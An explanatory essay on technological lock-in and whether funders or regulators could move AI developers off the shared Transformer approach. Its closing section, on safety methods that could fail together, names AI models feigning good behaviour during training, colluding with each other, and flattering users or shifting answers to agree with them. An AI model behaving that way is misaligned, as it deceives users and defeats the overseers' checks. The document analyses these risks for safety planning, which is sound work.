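# Can funders, regulators and consortia move AI developers off a shared approach?

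## How independent developers get stuck on one technology, and what a coordinator can change

A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier choices as well as on the merits of the options. Economists and historians use the idea to explain why an industry may settle on one keyboard layout, railway gauge or reactor design and stay with it for decades. The usual cause is increasing returns to adoption, which means that each new user makes a technology more valuable or cheaper for the next one. When these returns are strong, they can lead to lock-in, where each user stays with a technology because the others do, even if an alternative would serve them all better.

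Independent developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use much the same kind of neural network, similar chips and similar methods for making models behave well. Researchers disagree on whether this is the best available paradigm, meaning the architecture, training methods, tools and tests that most people in a field take for granted at a given time. If it is not, the developers might need a coordinator, which is a funder, regulator, standards body or consortium that tries to change what many independent developers do.

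What a coordinator can achieve depends on why developers stay with the shared technology. In a coordination problem, everyone would gain by moving together and nobody would then want to move back, so temporary pressure may be enough. In a cooperation problem, everyone would also gain by moving together, but each developer would gain more by moving back alone, so the pressure has to last.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

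Increasing returns have several sources. Production gets cheaper with volume, engineers learn from use, and suppliers build tools for whatever most people already have. Some goods also become more useful as more people use compatible ones, which economists call a network effect. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of track gauge. A gauge is worth more to a railway when more connecting railways use it.

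According to W. Brian Arthur of the Santa Fe Institute, the economist Alfred Marshall saw in 1890 that a market of this kind would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start", but Marshall had no way to tell which firm that would be. Arthur addressed this by treating the market's growth as a sequence of partly random events. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gives the standard version of this approach.

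Two technologies, A and B, compete for two types of adopter. R-types have a natural preference for A and S-types for B. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses once. To an S-type, A is worth a_S + s·n_A and B is worth b_S + s·n_B. Here a_S and b_S are the values the S-type would put on each technology with no other users, n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already adopted each, and s is the benefit from every earlier adopter. An S-type gives up its preferred B and takes A when

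n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S)/s.

The R-types have a matching condition for giving up A. Suppose S-types prefer B by 4 units and each earlier adopter adds 0.1 units to a technology's value. S-types switch to A once it leads by more than 4/0.1 = 40 adopters. From then on, R-types choose A because they like it and S-types choose it because more people use it, so the lead can only grow.

Before that point, each new adopter is equally likely to be an R-type, who raises the lead by one, or an S-type, who lowers it by one. If the R-types are a mirror image of the S-types, this random walk stops when either technology leads by 41. It is certain to stop, after 41 × 41 = 1,681 adopters on average, but nobody can predict which technology will win. Stronger returns end the contest sooner. At 0.4 per adopter, a lead of 11 is enough, and the average falls to 121 adopters. *On Competing Technologies and Historical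 Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), the first version of the model, calls this property non-ergodicity, meaning that small early events do not average out and can settle the market shares for good.

Lock-in does little harm in this example because the two technologies are equally good overall, but with different numbers it can do much more. Suppose all adopters are alike, A is worth 6 to the first of them and gains 0.1 with each adoption, and B starts at 5 and gains 0.3. Each adopter makes the better choice for themselves by taking A, since B never gets the users that would improve it. After a hundred adoptions, A is worth 16 to the next person, but B would have been worth 35 if the same hundred people had chosen it.

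Arthur concluded that standard taxes and subsidies do not easily change such an outcome, and the earlier example suggests why. Suppose A leads by 60, the two types arrive equally often, and a government pays newcomers just enough to choose B. An S-type needs 2 units and an R-type needs 10. Paying only the S-types holds the lead steady, because the R-types keep choosing A. Paying everyone costs about 101 units in total to bring the lead down to 40, where S-types start choosing B without a subsidy. From a lead of 200, it costs about 1,928 units. Arthur also found that expectations can make matters worse, because adopters who expect others to choose A have another reason to choose it themselves.

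### Ten developers and a better technology

Adopters in Arthur's example never reconsider their choice, but developers of software or AI models do so with every new product. A second example fits them better. Ten developers all use an old technology with quality 3, and a new one with quality 5 is available. Each developer's benefit is the quality of the technology it uses, plus 0.5 for every other developer using the same one.

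| Other developers already on the new technology | Payoff from staying | Payoff from switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 9.5 |

All ten developers would be better off on the new technology, where each would get 9.5 instead of 7.5, but a developer that switches alone drops to 5. A developer gains by switching only once three others have switched. After that, each departure makes the old technology worse for those who remain, and the rest follow.

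Switching costs are whatever a developer must spend or give up to change technology, including retraining staff and rewriting software. They increase the number of other developers who must switch before it is worth joining them. If switching costs are 1 unit, a developer needs four others to have switched first. If they exceed 2 units, they outweigh the whole gain, and ten developers using an inferior technology are right to stay with it.

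Without such costs, it is not obvious that ten sensible developers would remain stuck. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, found that the benefits of a common standard cannot trap an industry in a worse one if firms have complete information and identical preferences. Suppose the developers decide in turn. The tenth will switch if the other nine have. The ninth knows this, so it will switch if the first eight have, and so on back to the first developer, which can switch knowing that the rest will follow.

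The chain of moves breaks when developers are unsure whether others will follow. Farrell and Saloner showed that incomplete information can produce "excess inertia", in which an industry fails to move to a better standard. In the ten-developer example, if the first mover believes that either all the others will follow or none will, moving is better than staying only when it thinks the chance of being followed is above 56 per cent. At even odds, moving is worth 7.25 on average and staying is worth 7.5, so even a developer that likes the new technology stays with the old one. All ten may be willing to move but stay because they doubt that the others will follow.

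*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) finds that when a transition must be gradual, early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the temporary losses from incompatibility. It also identifies the opposite danger, excess momentum, in which a change may go ahead too readily because those who move don't have to count the loss to the users they leave stranded. In the table, that loss takes the last holdout from 7.5 to 3.

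### Subsidies, mandates, pledges and information

A funder can subsidize the first developers to move. If developers move one at a time and consider only their present payoffs, the first needs slightly more than 2.5 units, the second slightly more than 1.5, the third slightly more than 0.5, and the fourth nothing. The subsidy totals about 4.5 units per period until the others have moved, after which the joint gain is 20 units per period. The funder can then stop paying, because a developer that returned alone to the old technology would see its payoff fall from 9.5 to 3. A guarantee may be cheaper still. Suppose the funder promises to pay any developer that moves and finds fewer than three others there slightly more than its loss. Moving is then the better choice whatever the others do, so if the developers believe the promise, all ten move and the funder pays nothing.

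A mandate is a binding rule, or a condition of purchase or funding, that requires a given technology or practice. Here it doesn't have to cover every developer. A government that is a large customer of three developers could require the new technology from those three, and the other seven would follow out of self-interest. The rule could then be repealed without developers switching back. But the effects of a mistaken mandate are just as lasting. If the new technology's real quality is 2, forcing everyone onto it takes each developer from 7.5 to 6.5, and repeal does not bring them back, because the first to return would get only 3.

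Pledges work by changing what developers expect each other to do. Suppose each developer promises to move if at least three others sign. Once four have signed, each gets a higher payoff from keeping its word (6.5) than from breaking it (6), so no court has to enforce the pledge, and the remaining six have reason to join. The four's payoffs do fall below their original 7.5 for a time, which may deter a company with impatient investors. A pledge that takes effect only when all ten sign avoids this dip but gives every developer a veto.

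The effect of better information depends on what it is about. Proof that the new technology has quality 5 changes nothing if everyone already knew this and was waiting for the others. A test that revealed a quality above 7.5 would lead a developer to switch alone. Below that level, the useful information is about other developers' intentions, and it has to raise the first mover's confidence above 56 per cent. Farrell and Saloner also considered how far communication can overcome the problem. It should help most where all parties want the change but don't know that the others do. Where some prefer the old standard, talking may only confirm to the willing that they would be moving alone.

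### When each developer would rather go back

Developers can get stuck even without the network effect. In this case, the old option earns a developer 3 and the new one earns it 2, but each developer that switches also creates a public benefit of 4. Each switch would raise total value from 3 to 6, but no developer switches on its own because it would earn 1 less. The new option might be a safety practice that delays every product by some months. A safety practice here means the methods a developer uses to make its models behave well and to decide whether they may be trained further or released.

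The developers' incentives depend on who receives the public benefit. If the ten developers share it equally, each adoption gives every one of them 0.4. When all ten have moved, each gets 2 + 4 = 6, but one that goes back gets 3 + 3.6 = 6.6. This is a cooperation problem, because every developer prefers all moving to none moving, but would like to be the only one that doesn't move. If the benefit goes entirely to outsiders, the developers have no common interest in moving. Each loses 1 by doing so, and the outsiders must pay or compel them.

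The same four instruments now work differently. A subsidy has to exceed 0.6 for each developer (or 1, if outsiders get the benefit), and the funder must pay all ten developers for as long as it wants the practice to continue. Each signatory of a pledge gains by breaking it. Better information about the options does not help, because the developers already understand their situation, though publishing who has complied makes a breach easier to punish. A mandate works while the expected penalty is larger than the gain from cheating. If inspectors catch one breach in five, the fine has to be above 3. The developers return to the old option if the rule is repealed.

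One of these problems can turn into the other. If each fellow user again adds 0.5, and the private qualities stay at 3 and 2, a developer using the new practice with the nine others gets 6.5 before any share of the public benefit, but would get only 3 by going back alone. Shared tools and trained staff can therefore keep developers using a practice with lower private quality after enforcement has lapsed. Building them is one way for a coordinator to make a single push enough where permanent enforcement would otherwise be needed, although the developers may still have reason to lobby together for a return to the old practice.

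### Is harmful lock-in common?

This arithmetic doesn't show how often industries get stuck in practice. The case that began the argument is the QWERTY typewriter keyboard, described by David (1985) in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his machine to stop the typebars from jamming, and in 1873 the arms maker Remington took over its manufacture. The machine cost $125 and sold poorly. By David's estimate, there were not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s. Designs without typebars, which avoided the jamming problem, were already appearing. Some had a keyboard called the "Ideal", with ten letters in its home row that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Even so, between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these rival machines began to offer QWERTY as an option.

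David traced the change to touch typing, which arrived late in the 1880s and which its inventors had adapted to Remington's keyboard. He identified three conditions. A typewriter was worth little without a typist who knew its layout (technical interrelatedness). The costs of a typing system fell as more machines and typists shared one layout (economies of scale). Retraining a typist was expensive (quasi-irreversibility of investment). Manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, so they adapted to the typists. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining that a typist could take to another firm.

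David thought the industry had standardised on the wrong system. His evidence was that users of the rival Dvorak keyboard, which August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932, held most of the world's typing speed records, and that US Navy experiments in the 1940s had found that retraining paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. He also cited Apple's advertising, which claimed typing speeds 20 to 40 per cent higher. This is weak evidence that the standard keyboard was inferior. David warned that his story "does not establish how much of the world works this way", but he believed there were many more such cases.

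Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, disputed the claim that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. They reviewed records of typing experiments and ergonomic studies and concluded that there is virtually no evidence for it. If they are right, David's account of how the industry converged on QWERTY may still be entirely correct, but the convergence did little harm.

In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis divided path dependence into three degrees. In the first, early choices fix the outcome but nobody loses by it, as with the mirror-image technologies in Arthur's model. In the second, people later regret the outcome, although the choice was reasonable given what anyone knew at the time. In the third, people knew of a better, feasible alternative that was worth its switching costs, and failed to take it. Only the third is a failure that somebody could have corrected, and they doubted that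 it is at all common. The ten developers fall into the third degree because the example assumes that the new technology is better and that they all know it.

The sceptics have a good argument based on profit. Moving the ten developers costs about 4.5 units per period for a short while and yields 20 per period afterwards, so the owner of the new technology should be willing to pay the first three to move and recover the money from later licences. Spulber's *Unlocking Technology* similarly argues that lock-in is rare because consumers can coordinate and firms have incentives to make their systems work together when this is efficient. It confines network effects at most to information and communications technology and selected electronics, but this offers little reassurance about AI, which belongs to the first category. The profit argument is also weaker for a technology that nobody owns. The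 inventor of a published training method cannot charge later users for it, so has no reason to pay the early ones.

### Laboratory tests

Field evidence rarely settles whether people like what they are doing or are waiting for others to change first. *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, by Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, notes that it is hard to tell at any given moment whether a social norm reflects what people want or has outlived its support. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs and so knows which option is better.

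In 2009, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested in the laboratory whether people get stuck on an inferior technology, as is often said of the QWERTY keyboard. Their subjects chose repeatedly between two competing platforms, one of which was designed to be inferior. The experimenters controlled how much of a head start the inferior platform had, and in some sessions it began as a monopoly. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), a post on an economics blog, quotes their summary that in sixty iterations the subjects never got stuck on the inferior platform. In a passage reproduced in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Hossain and Morgan cited the lack of examples in both the field and the laboratory, and concluded that theorists had largely imagined the danger of getting stuck.

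That result is less robust than it sounds. A 2012 working paper, *Ongoing quest for QWERTY*, reports a successful replication and then a small change to the game. The experimenters raised some of the payoffs that players receive out of equilibrium, when they have not yet settled on a common platform. The change did not alter any player's best reply to the others, and by the usual theoretical criteria it should not have mattered, but the near-perfect move to the better platform disappeared. *Platform selection in the lab* reports further experiments in which an initial monopoly for the inferior platform did reduce efficiency, contrary to the earlier literature. It suggests that the subjects were learning by a process that was not fully rational. So people can escape a bad platform without help, but whether they do depends on details that an outside observer of a real industry is unlikely to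 know.

Experiments have also tested how many people it takes to overturn an established convention. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members were paired at random and each typed a name for a face in a picture. They earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. Players saw only their own choices and their partner's, and nobody told them how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name. The experimenters then added confederates who always used a different name.

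The ten groups formed five pairs. In each pair, confederates made up less than 25 per cent of one group and at least 25 per cent of the other. All five smaller minorities, the largest of which was 21 per cent, failed to establish the new name, and an average of only 6 per cent of the ordinary members in their groups were using it at the end. All five larger minorities succeeded. At 25 to 27 per cent they won over between 72 and 100 per cent of the ordinary members, and at 31 per cent they won over everyone. In one pair, the group that succeeded had only one more confederate than the group that failed.

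A quarter is a surprisingly small share, since in the ten-developer example, with two technologies of equal quality, a developer would wait until five of the other nine had moved. The difference probably comes from the short memories of players in the experiment, who behaved as if they were responding to roughly their last dozen meetings. When confederates make up a quarter of the group, a player will by chance see a majority for the new name in about one in seventy stretches of twelve meetings, and will then start using it with others. Developers who follow the whole industry in the trade press would be harder to tip this way.

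Centola and colleagues say that 25 per cent is not a universal threshold. Their model predicts only a slightly larger one when people are biased towards the existing convention, but the experiment did not test this, and switching in it required no retraining or rewriting of code. The confederates also ignored their own losses, which few companies can do for long, so a funder that wanted a committed minority among developers would have to pay for it.

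### Light-water reactors: a lock-in that a state helped to create

In Arthur's model the small early events are random, but in the history of nuclear power a government supplied them. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water to slow the neutrons and carry off the heat, while its early rivals used gas as the coolant or heavy water as the moderator. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) describes light water as a case of lock-in, in which a design that specialists considered inferior to others dominates the power-reactor market. Cowan attributes this largely to early adoption and heavy development by the US Navy, which wanted reactors for submarines. By the time a civilian market opened, light water had a long lead in engineering experience. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, which relies on Cowan, notes that in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled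 reactors had seemed likely to dominate.

The US government gave nuclear power a lot of financial support. The Atomic Energy Commission, which was in charge of nuclear development, accounted for about 20 per cent of all federal research spending just after the Second World War and about 10 per cent by the early 1960s, according to the US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017). On average, the agency spent around 40 per cent of its research budget on power reactors. The government also took on part of the industry's liability for accidents under the Price-Anderson Act. The study's estimate, which is quite uncertain, is that this was worth at least as much through 2005 as all the agency's spending on civilian power-reactor research between 1954 and 1972.

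The increasing returns here came mostly from learning and had little to do with compatibility, since one power station does not need its neighbour to use the same reactor. Learning can therefore cause lock-in well outside the industries to which Spulber confines network effects. The case also resembles the mistaken mandate in the ten-developer example, except that the Navy was choosing a reactor for submarines, and its choice happened to give that design a head start among utilities.

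The loss from this is much harder to estimate than any loss from the QWERTY keyboard. An employer can test Dvorak by retraining a few typists and timing them. Gas-cooled and heavy-water reactors never received comparable development in the United States, so the judgement that they were better rests on engineers' expectations.

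## Whether AI research has converged on one approach, and whether that is a mistake

Developers build nearly all leading AI models in broadly the same way. They train a type of neural network called the Transformer on an enormous amount of text, then train it further by rewarding good answers, all on similar chips. Like gas-cooled nuclear reactors, most alternatives have never received comparable development, so it is hard to tell whether developers are stuck with an inferior approach or have found a good one.

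### What developers share

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts in small steps. A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. Researchers at Google introduced a neural network called the Transformer in 2017 to translate languages. Its main operation, attention, calculates how relevant every earlier token is to each token and combines information from those earlier tokens in proportion to their relevance.

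*Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) describes two waves of convergence in machine learning. Around 2015, neural networks largely replaced other general methods in research on language and images. The Transformer then displaced each field's dominant specialised networks, which were recurrent for language and convolutional for images. Researchers in each field found that they could now easily read the other's papers. This is an increasing return to adoption, because skills and tools from one field became useful in the other.

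In pretraining, a model learns to predict text and acquires most of its capabilities. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people judge the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the first model learns to give answers that the second scores highly. In a variant, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), another AI system does some or all of the judging according to written principles. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* (Gleave, 2025) dates extensive training for step-by-step reasoning to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek soon had their own reasoning models.

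Nvidia is the largest supplier of chips for training frontier models, and developers have written much of their software for its products. Google designs its own chips, and China is trying to move its developers to domestic ones.

Outsiders can't fully check how closely developers' leading models resemble each other, so they have to infer some of it. Gleave, who works at the safety research organisation FAR.AI, notes that developers used to publish nearly everything about how they pretrained Transformers but now keep even the number of parameters in their leading models secret.

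### Evidence that research has narrowed

The largest attempt to measure convergence is *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 7.2 million English-language computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. The researchers extracted the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and calculated the Gini coefficient of keyword use for each year. The coefficient is 0 if all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 if a single keyword accounts for almost all use.

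The coefficient was flat until 2017, the year the Transformer appeared, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 within eight years. If use were equal within the top fifth of keywords and within the rest, the coefficient would be 0.26 when that fifth accounted for 46 per cent of all uses and 0.33 when it accounted for 53 per cent. Citations also became more concentrated. Their coefficient rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 and then fell slightly.

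Lu and colleagues also followed 3.7 million authors. They labelled each author each year as AI, systems or theory, depending on where most of that year's papers fell, and counted 918,862 changes of label. Of these, 53.81 per cent ended in AI. With only three labels, this is a smaller imbalance than it may seem. If every change were either into or out of AI and the two flows were equal, half of all changes would end in AI. The figure implies a net gain for AI of at least 70,000 changes, but it covers the whole period since 1990, so it can't by itself show what happened after the Transformer.

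The keyword result has a similar weakness. AI's share of computer-science papers rose from 40 per cent to over 55 per cent between 2017 and 2025, which could make keywords more concentrated even if nobody inside AI had changed research topic. Keywords are also a proxy for ideas. Two groups can use the same words for different methods, and someone who moves from databases into AI need not work on Transformers. The data are fairly good evidence that computer science has shifted towards AI, but weaker evidence that AI research has narrowed around one architecture.

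Another of the study's results points the other way. Lu and colleagues counted a noun as an idea if it appeared in at least ten papers in two consecutive years, and recorded when new ideas arrived. The rate of new ideas jumped after AlexNet, a neural network for recognising images that appeared in 2012, and again after the Transformer. The rate fell back each time, which they interpret as exhaustion, but AI's lead over the rest of computer science in producing new ideas widened with each breakthrough. They say too few years have passed since 2022 to draw a definite conclusion about large language models.

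Conferences may add to the narrowing by accident. Several of the largest now require authors who submit more papers to review more. In a simulation by Lu and colleagues with 100 scientists, five of them prolific, this rule gave the prolific authors more say over what was accepted, and the accepted topics clustered around their tastes. The experimenters set the simulation's parameters by hand, so it shows only that this can happen. It is still a useful warning for a coordinator, because the conferences were only trying to solve a shortage of reviewers.

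None of this could show that the chosen approach is inferior. A field that had found the best method would also concentrate on it.

### The hardware lottery

Research ideas in computing need machines to run on, which gives early winners an advantage. Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

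Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, including backpropagation, the procedure for calculating how to adjust each parameter. But the field took about three decades to accept deep networks as promising. Training them is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, which ordinary processors did badly because data had to pass through a single channel between processor and memory. Several groups built special machines for neural networks in the late 1980s and 1990s, but without a consumer market these were too expensive to keep improving.

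The solution was graphics processors, which were developed for video games and perform many simple calculations at once. Researchers began to use them for neural networks in the 2000s. Hooker illustrates the difference with two experiments. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another group solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics processors.

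No coordinator planned this escape. People who bought games had paid for the development of the alternative hardware, so AI researchers did not have to. A new approach to AI may not have a similar market to draw on. Hooker reports that a next-generation chip typically takes two to three years and costs $30 million to $80 million to produce, and that designing one makes economic sense only if it will be used for more than three years. Chip makers therefore design for methods that already have customers. As in Arthur's model, a method's existing users attract new ones, here by making it worthwhile to design better chips for it.

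Hardware designed for the dominant approach can hold back its rivals, as it did with capsule networks. Their inventors wanted to correct weaknesses in convolutional networks, such as difficulty recognising rotated objects. The new operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics processors and Google's AI chips, both optimised for multiplying tables of numbers. Fishman and Hancox-Li give a similar explanation for the slow progress of spiking networks, whose artificial neurons, like biological ones, respond only when their inputs change. These networks would use much less energy, but standard hardware handles them badly. More recently, *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raised the same concern about text diffusion, a way of generating text that might prove better in the long run but lacks efficient hardware.

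Hooker acknowledges a gap in the argument. Nobody can rerun history with different chips, so it is hard to know whether capsule networks failed because of the hardware or would have failed anyway. Algorithms also influence hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for new kinds of hardware before the hardware is widely available, which would also help create a market for it. This plan is reasonable for a small change in chip design, but much less reasonable for a change that needs a new factory.

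### The dispute over the Transformer's capability

People who call the shared approach suboptimal may mean that another approach would eventually produce more capable models, similar models at lower cost, or safer models. A developer has good commercial reasons to care about capability and cost, but a weaker reason to care about safety where others would suffer most of the harm. An approach could also do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so the evidence for each should be considered separately.

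On capability, one of the best-known critics is Llion Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 Transformer paper and later co-founded the Tokyo company Sakana AI. In a talk reported by the technology news site VentureBeat, he said that more money and talent had narrowed AI research. By his account, investors want returns, academics choose safe projects, and researchers doing standard work have to assume that three or four other groups are doing much the same. He thinks the Transformer's success is part of the problem because it "stopped us from looking for better", and that more people would be searching for a replacement if it worked less well.

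Jones's most persuasive evidence is what happened just before the Transformer appeared, when many researchers were making small improvements to recurrent networks. The new architecture made most of that work irrelevant. He recalled that his group at Google found it through lunchtime conversations, with no pressure from managers to work on anything in particular. He fears that another breakthrough of this kind may be close while most researchers are refining Transformers. He also said that important work on Transformers remains to be done, and that the field has enough people and money to explore more.

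Jones's company benefits if people believe this, but the example is fair. It also supports the opposite conclusion, because researchers who had worked for years on recurrent networks abandoned them when something better came along, without a subsidy or mandate. The difficulty was finding the better technology, and lock-in did not prevent its adoption.

In *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, Mabrok (2026) makes a more general version of the critics' case, arguing that science settles in a local optimum, where no small change improves a theory even though a very different one would be better. Funding agencies add to this by asking for preliminary results, which are easier to obtain inside an established framework. This is a good reason to fund some exploration, but the argument is by analogy and provides no evidence that a better framework exists for AI.

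Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out the defenders' case in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a safety plan from Google DeepMind. They expect the current paradigm to continue for the foreseeable future. They argue that its main inputs can plausibly keep growing until 2030, that it has a large head start in capital and trained people, and that its progress reduces the incentive to invest in rivals. They also know of no alternative, mature or nascent, that comes close to competing with it.

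The head start is large. Shah and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and that better algorithms have halved the computation needed for a given result about every eight months. If both trends continued, the incumbent's effective computation would grow 128-fold (16 × 8) while a rival spent two years in development. The rival could also use some of these gains, particularly if it ran on the same chips. Shah and colleagues also cite an estimate that the cost of training a frontier model grew by a factor of 2.4 a year between 2016 and 2024, or about 1,100-fold in all, so replacing recurrent networks was much cheaper than replacing Transformers would be now.

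But most of these arguments concern whether the paradigm will last, and they would apply equally to a bad technology that had become locked in. Only the lack of a competitive alternative bears on whether the paradigm is the best one, and that evidence is weaker because, as its defenders themselves point out, few people have an incentive to invest in alternatives. Shah and colleagues do not claim that the argument is decisive, and they note that rising costs also work against the paradigm by making a cheaper alternative more valuable.

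The two sides also mean different things by the current approach. Jones is tired of one architecture, the Transformer. Shah and colleagues define the paradigm as scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn them into capabilities, and finding algorithms that do so more efficiently. A successor to the Transformer that learned from large amounts of data would still fit this definition. Their examples of a departure from the paradigm are systems that make little use of learning, and emulations of human brains.

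Results so far favour the defenders on capability. When researchers released GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, in 2023, models did little better than guessing, according to Gleave. By late 2025 the best ones scored 90 per cent or more. Gleave also warned that answering multiple-choice questions is not the same as doing science. Still, critics now have to argue that another approach would have progressed even faster, and small experiments may not settle this. Shah and colleagues note that Transformers beat convolutional networks at recognising images only after training on far more than a million pictures. A comparison on a modest dataset would have favoured convolutional networks. A new approach might also look worse at first, like the technology in Arthur's model that starts behind but gains more from use.

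### Cheaper architectures that spread without a coordinator

The evidence on computing requirements is much more encouraging. Attention takes much more computation as texts get longer, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. A text of 1,000 tokens requires about 500,000 comparisons in each layer of the network. A text 100 times longer requires about 5 billion, or 10,000 times as many. While writing an answer, the model must also store information about every earlier token.

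*On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) explains the main alternative, linear attention, which summarises the preceding text in a state of fixed size. The model updates this state with each new token, so the computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. State-space layers, such as those in the Mamba architecture, also keep a fixed-size state. Such a summary loses detail, so it may not retain an exact figure from many pages back, which full attention can still look up.

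A hybrid model combines full-attention layers with layers whose memory does not grow with the text. If a 40-layer network keeps full attention in 10 layers, the memory that grows with the text is about a quarter of what it would be with full attention in all 40, and the model can still look back at individual tokens in those 10 layers.

Several large developers have moved in this direction. Nvidia builds its Nemotron 3 models mostly from Mamba-2 layers and mixture-of-experts layers, which use only part of the network for each token, and adds a few attention layers. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) claims the design is faster than a Transformer of similar size and as accurate as the best models on leading reasoning tests, but this is Nvidia's own assessment. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model that has 31.6 billion parameters and uses 3.2 billion of them at a time, and traces the design to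 two earlier Nvidia hybrids. By June 2026 Nvidia had scaled the architecture up to 550 billion parameters, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

*Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) lists models that keep full attention in only a minority of layers, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5, Google's Gemma 4, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Some use linear attention in the remaining layers, while others use attention limited to a window of recent tokens. These companies are in two countries and compete with each other, and nobody had to organise their move away from full attention in every layer.

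The ten-developer example suggests why switching to hybrid designs was easy. A developer that adopts one saves money even if no one else does the same, so it doesn't need to wait for three others. It can keep its chips, its data and most of its training methods. The new layers needed new software, but people who wanted to use the layers wrote it. *FlashQLA* (2026) cites a 2020 paper on linear attention, an open software library from January 2024 that runs such layers efficiently on existing hardware, and further software from Alibaba in April 2026. Switching costs fell over several years until large developers found the change worthwhile.

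Models without any attention have had less success. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding* notes that three of them, Mamba, Hyena and RWKV, stayed below 15 billion parameters. This is probably because full attention does something useful that its replacements don't yet do as well. Developers of hybrids could have removed the last attention layers too, but they kept them. Lock-in is a less likely explanation, but it remains possible because nobody has paid to test attention-free models at the largest scale.

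Developers can replace parts of the 2017 design one at a time when this saves money, so they are not locked into every detail of it. But hybrids are weak evidence of whether developers could adopt an approach that needed different chips and training from the start.

### Safety methods that could fail together

The shared approach looks weakest on safety. Developers know that no single method is reliable, so they combine several, a strategy called defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that this works only if the methods fail under different conditions. Suppose a developer uses ten methods, each with a 10 per cent chance of failure, and harm occurs only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of harm is 0.1 to the power of ten, or one in 10 billion. If all ten always fail together, the chance is still 10 per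 cent, the same as with one method.

Even a small common weakness greatly raises the total risk. If there is a 1 per cent chance of a condition that defeats all ten methods at once, the total risk is at least 1 per cent, which is 100 million times the figure for independent failures. Adding an eleventh method with the same weakness would not lower that minimum.

Dung and Mai compared seven methods for making models safe. Besides human and AI feedback, they considered weak-to-strong training, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, and debate, in which two models argue before a human judge. They also considered representation engineering, which finds patterns inside the network that correspond to concepts such as honesty and changes those patterns. The table gives their judgement of how well five of the methods would handle six possible problems.

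| Possible problem | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | Copes |
| The model learns early to feign good behaviour | May fail | May fail | May fail | Copes | May fail |
| AI systems collude | Copes | May fail | May fail | May fail | Copes |
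| Training on a narrow bad task causes wider misbehaviour | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | Copes |
| Judging a task is hardly easier than doing it | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | Copes |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail |

The first three methods share five of the six weaknesses. Dung and Mai say this is because all three follow the usual sequence of pretraining, fine-tuning and feedback, and assume that judging an answer is easier than producing it. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, and together would leave only the last weakness unaddressed. It is still unclear whether debate works in practice.

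These are two researchers' judgements, which they call exploratory, and they did not measure how often anything fails. There is some evidence of shared faults in practice. Gleave cites a 2023 experiment in which various models changed their answers to agree with whatever the user believed. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of one of its models because it flattered users too much. Training on human approval is an obvious possible cause, although the models also learned from much of the same text.

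Gleave observes that for many risks the world is only as safe as the least safe model. For these risks, a coordinator should want every developer to use the same varied set of methods, rather than each using a different method. Suppose ten developers each rely on one method with a 10 per cent chance of failure. If they all use the same one and it fails everywhere or nowhere, the chance that at least one model is unsafe is 10 per cent. If they use ten different methods that fail independently, the chance is 65 per cent. Variety helps when one developer combines several dissimilar methods, because harm then requires all of them to fail.

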